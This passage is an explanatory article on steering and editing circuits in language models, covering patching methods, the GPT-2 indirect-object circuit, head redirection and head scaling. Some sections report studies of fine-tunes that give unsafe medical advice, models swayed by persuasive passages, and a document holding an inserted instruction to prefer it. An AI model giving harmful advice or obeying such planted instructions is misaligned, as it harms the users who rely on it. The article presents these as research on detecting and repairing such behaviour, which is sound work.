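# Steering and editing circuits in language models, and why shared and shifting components make it hard

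## What a circuit is, and what it means to steer or edit one

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the arithmetic inside such a network produces a particular output. Much of it concerns circuits, which are small sets of a model's internal parts that together produce some behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name.

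Researchers look for circuits partly to learn where to intervene in a model. If a few components carry the information that decides between two names, changing those components should change which name the model outputs, and it often does. But the same components also do other things, and what they do may vary with the text.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that circuit researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads (12 of them in GPT-2 small) and one MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron. "Component" means either a head or an MLP block. No component overwrites the vector.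 Each one computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$x' = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier components have added, and an addition stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative. A head in layer 9 can therefore read directly what a head in layer 2 wrote, with six layers in between. Multiplying the output weights of the earlier component by the input weights of the later one gives the strength of that link. Any component can affect any later one in this way, so a change to one component can affect later ones that nobody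 was checking.

Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and they do it in two separable operations. To settle where to look, a head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including it. The closer the match between query and key, the more attention the head pays to that position, with the weights scaled to sum to one. To settle what to write, the head takes a value vector from each position it attends to, passes it through an output matrix and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position:

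$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Of a head's matrices, only the query and key matrices affect the attention weights $A_{ij}$, and only $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect the content it writes. One can therefore redirect a head's attention without changing its copying rule, or rescale what it writes without changing its attention. An earlier head can similarly change where a later head attends by altering its queries or keys, or change what the later head carries by altering its values.

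MLP blocks process each token position separately, so they cannot move information between positions. Researchers often picture them as a memory. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the first weight matrix as detecting patterns in the residual stream and the second as writing the associated content back.

All these components have to share a limited space, which they do through superposition. The network represents more features (properties of the text, such as being in French) than it has dimensions by giving the features directions that overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network that fitted five features into two dimensions once each feature was rare enough. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are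 active on the same input (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

### Circuits as subgraphs

A language model can be drawn as a graph in which each component is a node and an edge runs wherever the output of one component can feed another. This graph is dense because everything passes through the residual stream. A circuit is a sparse subgraph that is causally responsible for some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made this definition measurable by knocking out every node outside the circuit and recording the scores that the remaining nodes produce. They call a circuit faithful if it performs about as well on its own as the whole model does.

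Applying that definition requires choosing the nodes and the set of inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in the models it studies, or several hundred thousand nodes if each neuron inside the MLP blocks counts separately. Nodes can also be features, an approach that *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes alongside this one. The choice of inputs matters because a circuit is responsible for a behaviour on certain prompts, and the same subgraph may not be responsible for it when the prompts are worded differently.

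### Finding out what depends on what

The usual teaching example is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers score the model by its logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this type. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

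The measure is lenient. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at roughly 80 per cent, presumably because a word that is neither name can still rank first.

A second prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", differs from the first in one word, which changes the right answer to "John". Suppose we suspect that a head, H, carries the information about who is giving. The figures below are invented to illustrate a real procedure.

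| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, untouched | 15.0 | 12.0 | +3.0 |
| Second prompt, untouched | 12.2 | 14.8 | −2.6 |
| First prompt, H's output set to zero | 14.1 | 12.3 | +1.8 |
| First prompt, H's output copied from the second prompt | 13.6 | 13.2 | +0.4 |
| The same copy, reaching only the final scores | 14.9 | 12.0 | +2.9 |
| The same copy, reaching only the query of a later head, K | 13.7 | 13.0 | +0.7 |

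Setting H's output to zero is an ablation. The difference falls by 1.2, so H matters, but we don't learn what information it carries. It might be who gave the drink, or only that a name comes next. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on H's usual output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results and preferred mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over other inputs. They averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

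Activation patching here means copying H's output from the second prompt into a run on the first. The two unpatched runs differ by 5.6, and the patch closes 2.6 of that gap, or 46 per cent. The prompts differ only in the giver, so the patch isolates that information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Components that respond to something the two prompts share will not show up.

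The direction of the copy matters too. Putting activations from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary, and putting original activations into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one at a time has no effect, so neither appears to matter, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, restoring one at a time has no effect, but corrupting either one removes the answer.

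An ordinary patch lets H's altered output reach everything downstream, while path patching confines it to chosen routes. The version that Wang and colleagues introduced starts by running both prompts and storing all the activations. It then reruns the first prompt with H set to its value from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its stored value from the first, and records the input that the receiving component would get. In a last run on the first prompt, the receiver gets that recorded input and everything after it proceeds normally. In the invented example, H has almost no direct effect on the scores (a drop of 0.1) but a large effect through K's query (a drop of 2.3), so it influences the answer mainly by changing where K attends.

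Researchers use logits, even though probabilities are easier to grasp, because the residual stream is a sum. A component that always lowers the score of a repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. Probabilities don't add this way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a change of 2 logits can change a probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on where the model started. The logit difference also has a weakness, since a patch that damages the model can lower the score of a confident wrong answer and look like an improvement. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

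### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Using these tools, Wang and colleagues traced the task backwards from the output and identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Marks that word as following "John" |
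| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals a repeat and its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Signals the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last word | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Last word | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last word | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
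| Backup name mover | 8 | Last word | Varies | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

The circuit starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first one and write a signal about its position. Induction heads produce the same result indirectly. They normally continue a repeated pattern by raising the score of B after A B … A, which they can do because a previous token head has already written at B that A came before it. In the IOI circuit, the later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the repeated name, and nothing uses the prediction of B.

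The S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) collect this signal at the second "John" and carry it to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the name mover heads. The name movers copy whichever name they attend to by raising its score. For more than 95 per cent of the names tested, the input name was among their top five output tokens, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Without the inhibition signal, they would spread their attention over both names. The signal shifts their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

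What exactly does the inhibition signal contain? Wang and colleagues separated two ingredients, the identity of the repeated name and its position, by patching in the inhibition heads' outputs from sentences where one or both pointed the wrong way. The normal logit difference in this experiment was 3.55. Reversing the identity brought it down to 1.77, reversing the position to −0.99, and reversing both to −3.16. The two effects very nearly add up:

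$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ does the same for identity, with 0 for an unrelated name. With both reversed, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", and the name movers had indeed shifted their attention to the first "John". Four heads out of 144 were enough to turn the answer round.

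The last two classes, negative name movers and backup name movers, make the circuit harder to explain simply. Negative name movers (heads 10.7 and 11.10, counting layers and heads from zero) attend to names as the name movers do, but lower those names' scores. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedges the model's predictions, avoiding large penalties when they are wrong. They discovered the backup name movers when knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. This was an early example of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for a missing one.

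Run alone, the circuit reaches 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. But when the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found some that produced a difference of 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that don't depend on the circuit's 26 heads alone. The role of the MLP blocks is also largely unexplained. Removing any single block after the first does little harm, but removing all of these later blocks destroys the behaviour.

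Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, also found the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, and showed that most of its heads are used in a task about coloured objects too. The negative head behaves differently in GPT-2 medium, where it attends only to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John", which helps the model give the right answer.

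### Three ways to change an output

The simplest way to make the model finish the first prompt with "John" is to change the input, for instance by making Mary the giver. This leaves the model unchanged, and someone who understands the circuit can predict which rewordings will cause errors.

A second way is steering, which changes activations or attention while the model runs. It leaves the stored weights alone, so it lasts only as long as the operator applies it. Reversing the inhibition signal, as described above, is steering, even though Wang and colleagues did it to study the model rather than to get the wrong name. A common form adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes it as $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the stream at some layer and position, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. Other forms multiply a head's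 output by a constant or force its attention onto a chosen token.

Editing changes the weights, so its effects persist across all inputs. This makes it both attractive and risky. For example, if someone flipped the sign of a name mover head's output matrix and saved the model, the head would lower the logit of whatever name it attended to, in every sentence.

Steering changes a model's activations at run time, while editing changes its weights, whatever the purpose. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) changes the facts a model states, a typical aim of editing, but does so by transforming attention outputs at run time, with no weight update. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering signals into weight changes in individual components. Zhang and colleagues use "steering" more broadly, for any manipulation of a located component. Limiting the term to run-time changes is more useful for comparing experiments,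 because those changes can be switched on for one prompt and off for the next.

### Four tests for an intervention

The first test is whether the output changes as intended, how often, and by how much. This requires measuring the logits for "John" and "Mary" separately as well as the difference between them, because "John" can overtake "Mary" if the model gets better at predicting "John" or if it gets worse at everything.

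An intervention can pass that test and still work for the wrong reason, so the second test is whether the effect travels by the predicted route. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how easily an effect can take a different route when a patch replaces a component's output along only one direction. Suppose a component's output has two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts, but nothing downstream reads it. Later components would respond to the second, but it is dormant because it is zero on both prompts. Let the output be (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 means shifting B's output along that direction until its projection matches A's, which gives (0, 1). The patch activates the dormant coordinate and changes the model's answer, even though the model never used this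 component to tell the two prompts apart.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model, GPT-2 small. A direction in an MLP layer appeared to encode the position of the names in IOI sentences, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also proved that such patches are nearly equivalent to a common type of weight edit, so an edit can install a new fact where the model never stored the old one.

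The size of the effect does not help detect the illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a genuine direction can also have a larger effect than patching the whole component, and that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway without making any activation unusually large. Detecting the illusion requires checking the intermediate steps. For example, if the inhibition heads are supposed to act through the name movers' attention, that attention should change by about the right amount.

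The third test is specificity, the extent to which a circuit or an intervention affects its own task and leaves others unchanged. A faithful circuit may still fail this test, because a component may be necessary for one task only because it is necessary for every task. Li and Subramani make this objection to evaluating circuits by necessity and sufficiency alone. For example, an experimenter who measures only IOI would not see that changing a name mover also disrupts the copying of names in contracts or film reviews.

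The last question is whether the effect holds on new inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda say plainly that a patching result is evidence only about the prompts used to produce it. The original IOI sentences combined 100 one-token English first names with 15 templates, each of which also had a version with the first two names swapped. An intervention that works on held-out names in the same templates has passed an easy test. A harder test changes the sentence format, or repeats both names so that the signal the circuit relies on no longer distinguishes them.

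## Redirecting four attention heads to repair a copying circuit

In the IOI circuit, the inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. If this is a general way of choosing among candidates in a text, it should also work on a task unrelated to names, and a researcher who understands it should be able to switch it on where the model fails to use it. Merullo and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each, on a task that the model gets wrong about half the time.

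### Two tasks, mostly the same heads

The task, Colored Objects, is a simplified version of one in BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. A prompt describes three objects on a table, such as a green cup, a red pen and a black mug, and asks for the colour of one of them. A worked example with other objects comes first, to show that the reply should be a colour. On 1,000 such prompts, GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours on the table but picked the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the three.

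Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit by path patching between prompts that differed only in which object the question was about. As in IOI, duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeated word, which here is the second mention of the object. Content gatherer heads then attend from the end of the prompt to the question and move information about which object it names to that final position. The mover heads use this information in their queries to attend to the colours and copy one of them.

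To test the content gatherers, the researchers blocked their attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to chance, whereas blocking randomly chosen heads from the same layers in the same way left it at 49.9 per cent. The content gatherers therefore seem to supply nearly all the information the movers receive about which object the question refers to.

| Stage | IOI | Colored Objects |
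|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate token and induction heads | Largely the same heads |
| Tell the movers where to look | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 point to the name to avoid | Content gatherers 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 point to the object in question |
| Copy the answer | Movers, including 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 | The same movers, with different relative importance |
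| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover 19.1 | Head 19.1 has almost no effect |

Taking the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage of the patching gives 32 heads across the two tasks, and 25 of them (78 per cent) belong to both circuits. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover matter only for IOI, and the three content gatherers matter only for the colours task.

The inhibition heads were active on the colour task but did not help. Head 12.3 attended to the answer in the worked example and to the colours in the test question, but no more to the wrong colours than to the right one. Reducing the movers' attention to every candidate does not help them select the right one. Patching in the inhibition heads' outputs from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1 to 3 per cent, so these heads were slightly harmful. The negative mover put most of its attention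 on the first token of the prompt and typically less than 5 per cent on the colours, a pattern common in heads that contribute little.

Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't direct its inhibition heads properly because the information about the question arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so head 12.3 cannot use the output of head 12.15. This is a guess, but it would explain how a model can contain a useful component and still fail to use it.

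### Forcing the heads to attend to the wrong colours

The repair supplies the missing aim by hand. At the last token of the prompt, the researchers overrode the attention of heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 and 19.1 and placed half of it on each of the two wrong colours. If those colours are at positions $w_1$ and $w_2$, each head then writes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, x_{w_1} W_V W_O + \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_{w_2} W_V W_O .$$

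This is steering: each head still applies its own weights, but only to the two wrong colours.

The full intervention raised accuracy from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. Forcing only the three inhibition heads gave 81.5 per cent, and forcing only the negative mover 78.1. With the full intervention, the model still correctly answered all 496 prompts it had originally got right, as well as 441 of the 504 it had got wrong. Some of the model's errors have causes other than poor inhibition. Mover head 19.15, for example, tends to copy the word "brown" whether or not it is the answer, even from the worked example.

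Redirecting the inhibition heads is more informative about the IOI circuit than redirecting the negative mover. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong colours lowers their scores directly, whether or not the rest of the circuit is operating. The inhibition heads should instead act through the movers. Inhibition head 12.3 also directly lowers the scores of the colours it attends to, but Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the gain.

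They therefore checked the movers themselves. After the intervention, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 per cent on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 per cent. This fits a signal to avoid something, which should produce a larger fall than rise. The negative mover cannot have caused this shift, because it is in layer 19 and the main movers are in that layer or earlier ones.

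The movers' direct contribution to the right answer's score also roughly tripled. Across all the heads the researchers had not forced, the rank correlation between a head's gain and its original direct effect on the answer was 0.69. The gains were thus concentrated in the heads already doing the copying, as expected from the IOI circuit.

One weakness is that the researchers compared attention before and after the repair only on the 496 prompts that the model had answered correctly from the start. This keeps the comparison fair, since the model was doing the task properly in both conditions, but it leaves out the prompts where the repair turned a wrong answer into a right one. Given the jump in accuracy, the same shift probably happened on those prompts, though the attention figures do not show it directly.

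### Other tasks and larger models

The 78 per cent overlap is not typical of two arbitrary tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because its solution looked similar to IOI's. Both tasks require the model to pick one item from several in the text. They also measured two less similar tasks in GPT-2 medium. In Greater-Than, the model must complete a plausible end year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should exceed 32. In the other task, it must name the capital of a country.

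Of the 18 components in the Greater-Than circuit, four (22 per cent) also appear in the Colored Objects circuit and three (17 per cent) in the IOI circuit. Most of these are induction heads, and MLP blocks perform most of the numerical computation. The capital-city circuit shares four of its 16 components (25 per cent) with the circuits for both copying tasks. All four are movers, as expected, since a capital city also has to be copied to the end of the sentence. The earlier processing is mostly different from that in the copying tasks.

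These percentages use a different denominator from the 78 per cent, which is a share of all the heads in either circuit. As a share of the Colored Objects circuit alone, the overlap with IOI is 25 of 28 heads, or 89 per cent. The contrast between similar and dissimilar tasks is therefore real, though the exact figures depend on where one draws the boundary of a circuit. Merullo and colleagues say there is no settled way to draw that boundary, and researchers also dispute whether shared heads implement the same algorithm.

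The overlap in heads between tasks also varied with model size. In GPT-2 large, five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output were the same for IOI and Colored Objects, and all five were movers. In GPT-2 XL, none of the ten were the same. The heads' functions still looked similar across tasks, since four of the top ten IOI heads acted as movers and one as a negative mover on both. A larger network has more heads that can do a given job, so it may use different ones for each task.

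If two tasks use different heads with the same function, someone planning an intervention can't use a list of heads found on one task to tell which heads to change for the other. The analysis of the larger models was preliminary. It covered only direct effects on the output, not the inhibition stage, and the researchers did not attempt the repair in either model.

### Redirecting a model's report about its own activations

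Larger models sometimes use the same heads for different tasks. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed which position a model reported by redirecting the attention of one or two heads. The experiment used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

The researchers give the model a list of ten words and tell it that a researcher may have altered its internal state at one of them. In some runs, they add a concept vector to the residual stream at one word's position. To make the vector for a concept, they take the model's activation on a request to talk about that concept and subtract the average activation for the same request about many other words. The model must name the altered position or answer "none". The text is the same in every run, so the model cannot find the answer by reading it.

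The models gave the correct position in 54, 44 and 66 per cent of the altered runs respectively, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. The researchers tested only concepts they had selected because the models located them well. Random vectors of the same size produced almost no correct answers in Qwen and Gemma and about 7 per cent in Llama, so a large disturbance alone is not enough to produce these results.

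Zou and colleagues then searched for the heads that carry the position. In a run with a concept vector, they replaced one head's output at the end of the prompt with its output from an unaltered run and measured the loss of accuracy. Most heads made no difference. The largest losses came from one or two heads in a single layer: 24.29 and 24.31 in Qwen, 17.24 in Llama, and 29.1 and 29.11 in Gemma. Zou and colleagues call these router heads. When a word has been altered, the router heads attend more to the token just after it.

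In the redirection test, the researchers added the vector at one position but forced all of the router heads' attention onto the token after a different position. They tried all 90 pairs of different positions, labelling the positions with digits, letters or number words, either in order or shuffled. The table shows the average percentage of each answer.

| Model | Redirected position | Position with the vector | Any other position | "None" |
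|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 63.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.0 | 27.6 | 5.5 | 30.8 |

Qwen and Llama usually reported an alteration at a position where there had been none. The router heads evidently pass on whichever position they read from, much as a mover head copies whichever name it attends to. Control was weaker in Gemma. With digits or number words in their usual order, Gemma named the position that held the vector more often than the one the heads were redirected to, so information about the position must also reach the answer by another route.

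The router heads have much less influence over whether the model names a position or answers "none". That depends more on 32 "gate heads" in earlier layers. When Zou and colleagues replaced the outputs of Qwen's gate heads with those from an unaltered run, the share of "none" answers rose from 38 to 82 per cent. It was still 76 per cent when the router heads' outputs came from an altered run. Controlling only the router heads can therefore change which position the model names, but often cannot make it name one.

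*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found the same heads in a study of a different behaviour. It gave models multiple-choice questions along with a passage arguing for a wrong option. The two studies share several authors. In Llama 3 8B, a close predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, the head that mattered most was again 17.24. In Qwen the heads were again 24.29 and 24.31, and in Gemma 29.11. This does not contradict the GPT-2 XL result, because in both studies the model chooses one label from a short list. It does suggest that in models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, a few heads can still handle that choice in quite different settings.

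### Who supplies the right answer?

The repair of the colour task requires the experimenter to know already which two colours are wrong. Since the model always names one of the three colours, this amounts to knowing the answer. Anyone with that information could get 100 per cent by subtracting a large number from the two wrong logits, without knowing anything about circuits. The 93.7 per cent accuracy is therefore evidence about how the model works, but the repair can't make GPT-2 medium more accurate on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

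Follow-up work on GPT-2 small has the same limitation. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) used prompts that list some items to buy and then list all but one again, so the model should supply the missing item. Each inhibition head writes its signal mostly along one direction, and the researchers set the signal's strength for three heads at once. Different combinations of strengths sent a mover head's attention to different places in the list.

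Choosing the combination of settings based on the correct item's position raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64 to 86 per cent. With eight items, it reached only about 51 per cent, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. As lists approached ten items, the ranges of settings that selected each item became small and fragmented. Even when the correct answer is known in advance, adjusting these heads gives only limited control over which item the model copies.

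The persuasion study comes closer to a usable correction. Sun and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the persuasive passage and once with a neutral sentence in its place, and kept the cases where the passage changed a right answer to the wrong one it argued for. They then copied only head 17.24's attention pattern from the neutral run into the persuaded run. In Llama 3, this raised the probability of the right option by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 when they copied the head's whole output, so most of the head's effect came from where it attended. The corrective signal came from the model's own run on the neutral prompt, but someone still had to know which passage to remove.

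Sun and colleagues' last experiment removes that requirement. A simple classifier can distinguish the tokens of the right option from those of the persuader's option using the model's internal representations. The researchers therefore used questions with known answers to train a small correction to the keys of the decisive heads, then applied it to questions not used in training. Across four models, accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 percentage points, and at least 95 per cent of the right answers to neutral prompts stayed the same. The same kind of correction trained on random heads in those layers had a negligible effect.

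The correction had larger side effects on a second task, in which the model had to choose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an inserted instruction to prefer it. With the correction, the model chose that document less often, by 29 to 47 points. But when no document contained such an instruction, the corrected model kept its original choice only 68 to 82 per cent of the time.

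### Copying 17 heads from a base model

The right signal can also come from a second model. In a small exploratory experiment from 2026, a researcher took a version of Qwen2.5 7B that others had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice and repaired it with activations from the original model. The fine-tuning had used a low-rank adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The two models therefore represent text in much the same way, so a head's output from one should still work in the other.

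The method runs both models on the same prompt and overwrites chosen outputs in the harmful model with those from the original. The researcher divided the model into 1,008 units, consisting of 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks, and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. Rank the units by how much the adapter changed them, and keep the top 200.
2. Copy each one separately, and keep those that clearly push the model towards safe answers on multiple-choice medical questions.
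3. Check the survivors on school science questions, to catch units that appear to help only because they damage the model.
4. Add the remaining units one at a time, keeping each if the medical score improves and the science score does not fall too far.

This left 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices, even though the adapter had been attached to an MLP block. How much the adapter had changed a unit was slightly negatively correlated with how well that unit restored safe behaviour (rank correlation −0.17), so searching for the largest weight changes would have led to the wrong units.

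A separate language model then graded written answers to 36 new medical questions, without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tune with 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tune with three safe answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tune with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
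| Fine-tune with an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Nobody had to mark the right answer to each question, because the original model supplied the activations. But the operator must have the original model and run it alongside the fine-tuned one. Someone with the original could use it instead, unless the fine-tuning had also added something worth keeping. The experiment did not test that case, because the model was fine-tuned only to give bad advice. Putting three example answers in the prompt produced nearly as many safe answers without access to the model's internals, but it let through nine unsafe answers, compared with one for the copied heads.

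The 17 heads also seem to affect more than medical advice. Copying them raised the medical score by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units, but it also raised the science score by 4.3, compared with 0.2. A repair confined to medical advice should not have changed the science score. The change did no visible harm, however, as accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100 per cent.

The method worked on a Llama 3.1 8B fine-tune only after the researcher loosened the limit on changes to the science score. The search then chose 14 units, and safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama. Each result comes from a single run with a few dozen questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

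The poor result from removing a single direction may depend on the measure used. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* studies similar fine-tunes, but counts misaligned answers to general questions rather than bad medical advice. Removing one direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 11.25 to about 1 per cent. Removing the same direction from a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports cut the rate from 20.2 to 4.5 per cent. A single direction might account for most of the spread of misalignment to other topics while the bad medical advice depends on many heads, but neither experiment measured both kinds of answer.

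## Scaling heads to choose between remembered and supplied facts

To repair the colour task, the experimenter had to know which colours were wrong, but an operator often knows only which source of information to trust. A language model can answer a factual question from what it learned in training or from a statement in the prompt, and the two may disagree. A firm whose assistant reads the latest price list wants the model to use the prompt, while someone worried about false text planted in a web page wants it to use what it learned in training. If the two answers come through different heads, the operator should be able to choose either source by scaling a head's output up or down, without knowing the answer in advance.

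### Reversing one head in Pythia-1.4b

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) set up this conflict with world capitals. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. "London" is the supplied answer and "Warsaw" the remembered one. They paired each country with the capitals of all the others, which gave 62,992 prompts, and classified each reply by the city it contained.

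The main model, Pythia-1.4b, comes from a series with public training data, which made it possible to count how often each name appears in that data. The model gave a country's real capital more often when the country appeared more often in the data, and it repeated the supplied city less often when that city appeared more often. Larger models in the series also gave more remembered answers.

Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in all. Yu and colleagues scored each one by its direct contribution to the two answers. They took the vector $o_h$ that the head adds to the residual stream at the end of the prompt, and multiplied it by the vectors $u$ that the model uses to turn the final stream into a logit for each city:

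$$c_h = o_h \cdot u_{\text{Warsaw}} - o_h \cdot u_{\text{London}}$$

A head that adds 3.0 to the logit of "Warsaw" and 1.0 to that of "London" scores 2.0, so it promotes the remembered answer. Computing the score requires no patching, but it leaves out the head's effects through later components. The researchers computed it on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory, and then tried rescaling the most promising heads. Head 15.7 had the strongest effect among those promoting remembered answers, and head 19.14 had the strongest among those promoting supplied ones.

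Rescaling multiplies a head's value vectors by a constant. The best constant for head 15.7 was −0.7, which reverses the head's usual output and shrinks it to 70 per cent of its size. If the head normally adds 2.0 logits to the lead of "Warsaw" over "London", it now subtracts 1.4. The direct change is 3.4 logits, compared with 2.0 for setting the head to zero.

Over all 62,992 prompts, this raised supplied answers from 26 to 86 per cent and cut remembered ones from 43 to 4 per cent. It also cut replies that named neither city from about 31 to 10 per cent. On balance, a third of the gain in supplied answers came from prompts on which the model had previously named neither city, usually repeating the name of the country instead.

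The intervention also changed the form of the replies. The number that began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440. A reply that copies the opening of the false statement is already likely to copy its last word, so part of the effect may come from how the reply starts. Yu and colleagues suggest that suppressing the head makes the model pay more attention to the prompt, but they did not test this.

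Getting the model to answer from memory was much harder. Scaling up head 15.7 raised the share of remembered answers from 43 to only 50 per cent, and reversing head 19.14 also had little effect. Yu and colleagues think the MLP blocks may supply much of the remembered fact, in which case attention heads would control only part of it.

The researchers then applied the same heads and constants to CounterFact, a collection of facts from many domains, such as which company developed a product. Supplied and remembered answers both became rarer, and invalid answers became more common. This may be because head 15.7 seems to handle geography rather than remembered facts in general. Its weights show that the directions in which it writes most strongly correspond largely to places and nationalities, such as "Italian", "Greek" and "Brazil". A second head, 11.11, had a similar effect on capitals, but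 its weights showed no such readable pattern.

### Pruning memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general distinction between memory heads, which promote the answer learned in training, and context heads, which promote the answer in the prompt. They suggest that a head cannot play both roles when the two sources conflict.

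In their account of GPT-2 XL, information about the question reaches the last token first, and heads in the middle and late layers then fetch an answer from one of two places. Blocking attention to the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement made it less likely. The remembered answer therefore seems to come partly through the country's name, where earlier layers have added information about the country.

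Jin and colleagues' method, PH3, uses path patching to score the heads and then removes some of them. The altered prompt has a marker for an unknown word in place of the false capital. A head's score is the fall in the supplied answer's lead when that head alone takes its output from the altered prompt:

$$S_h = \big[P(\text{London}) - P(\text{Warsaw})\big]_{\text{original}} - \big[P(\text{London}) - P(\text{Warsaw})\big]_{h\text{ patched}}$$

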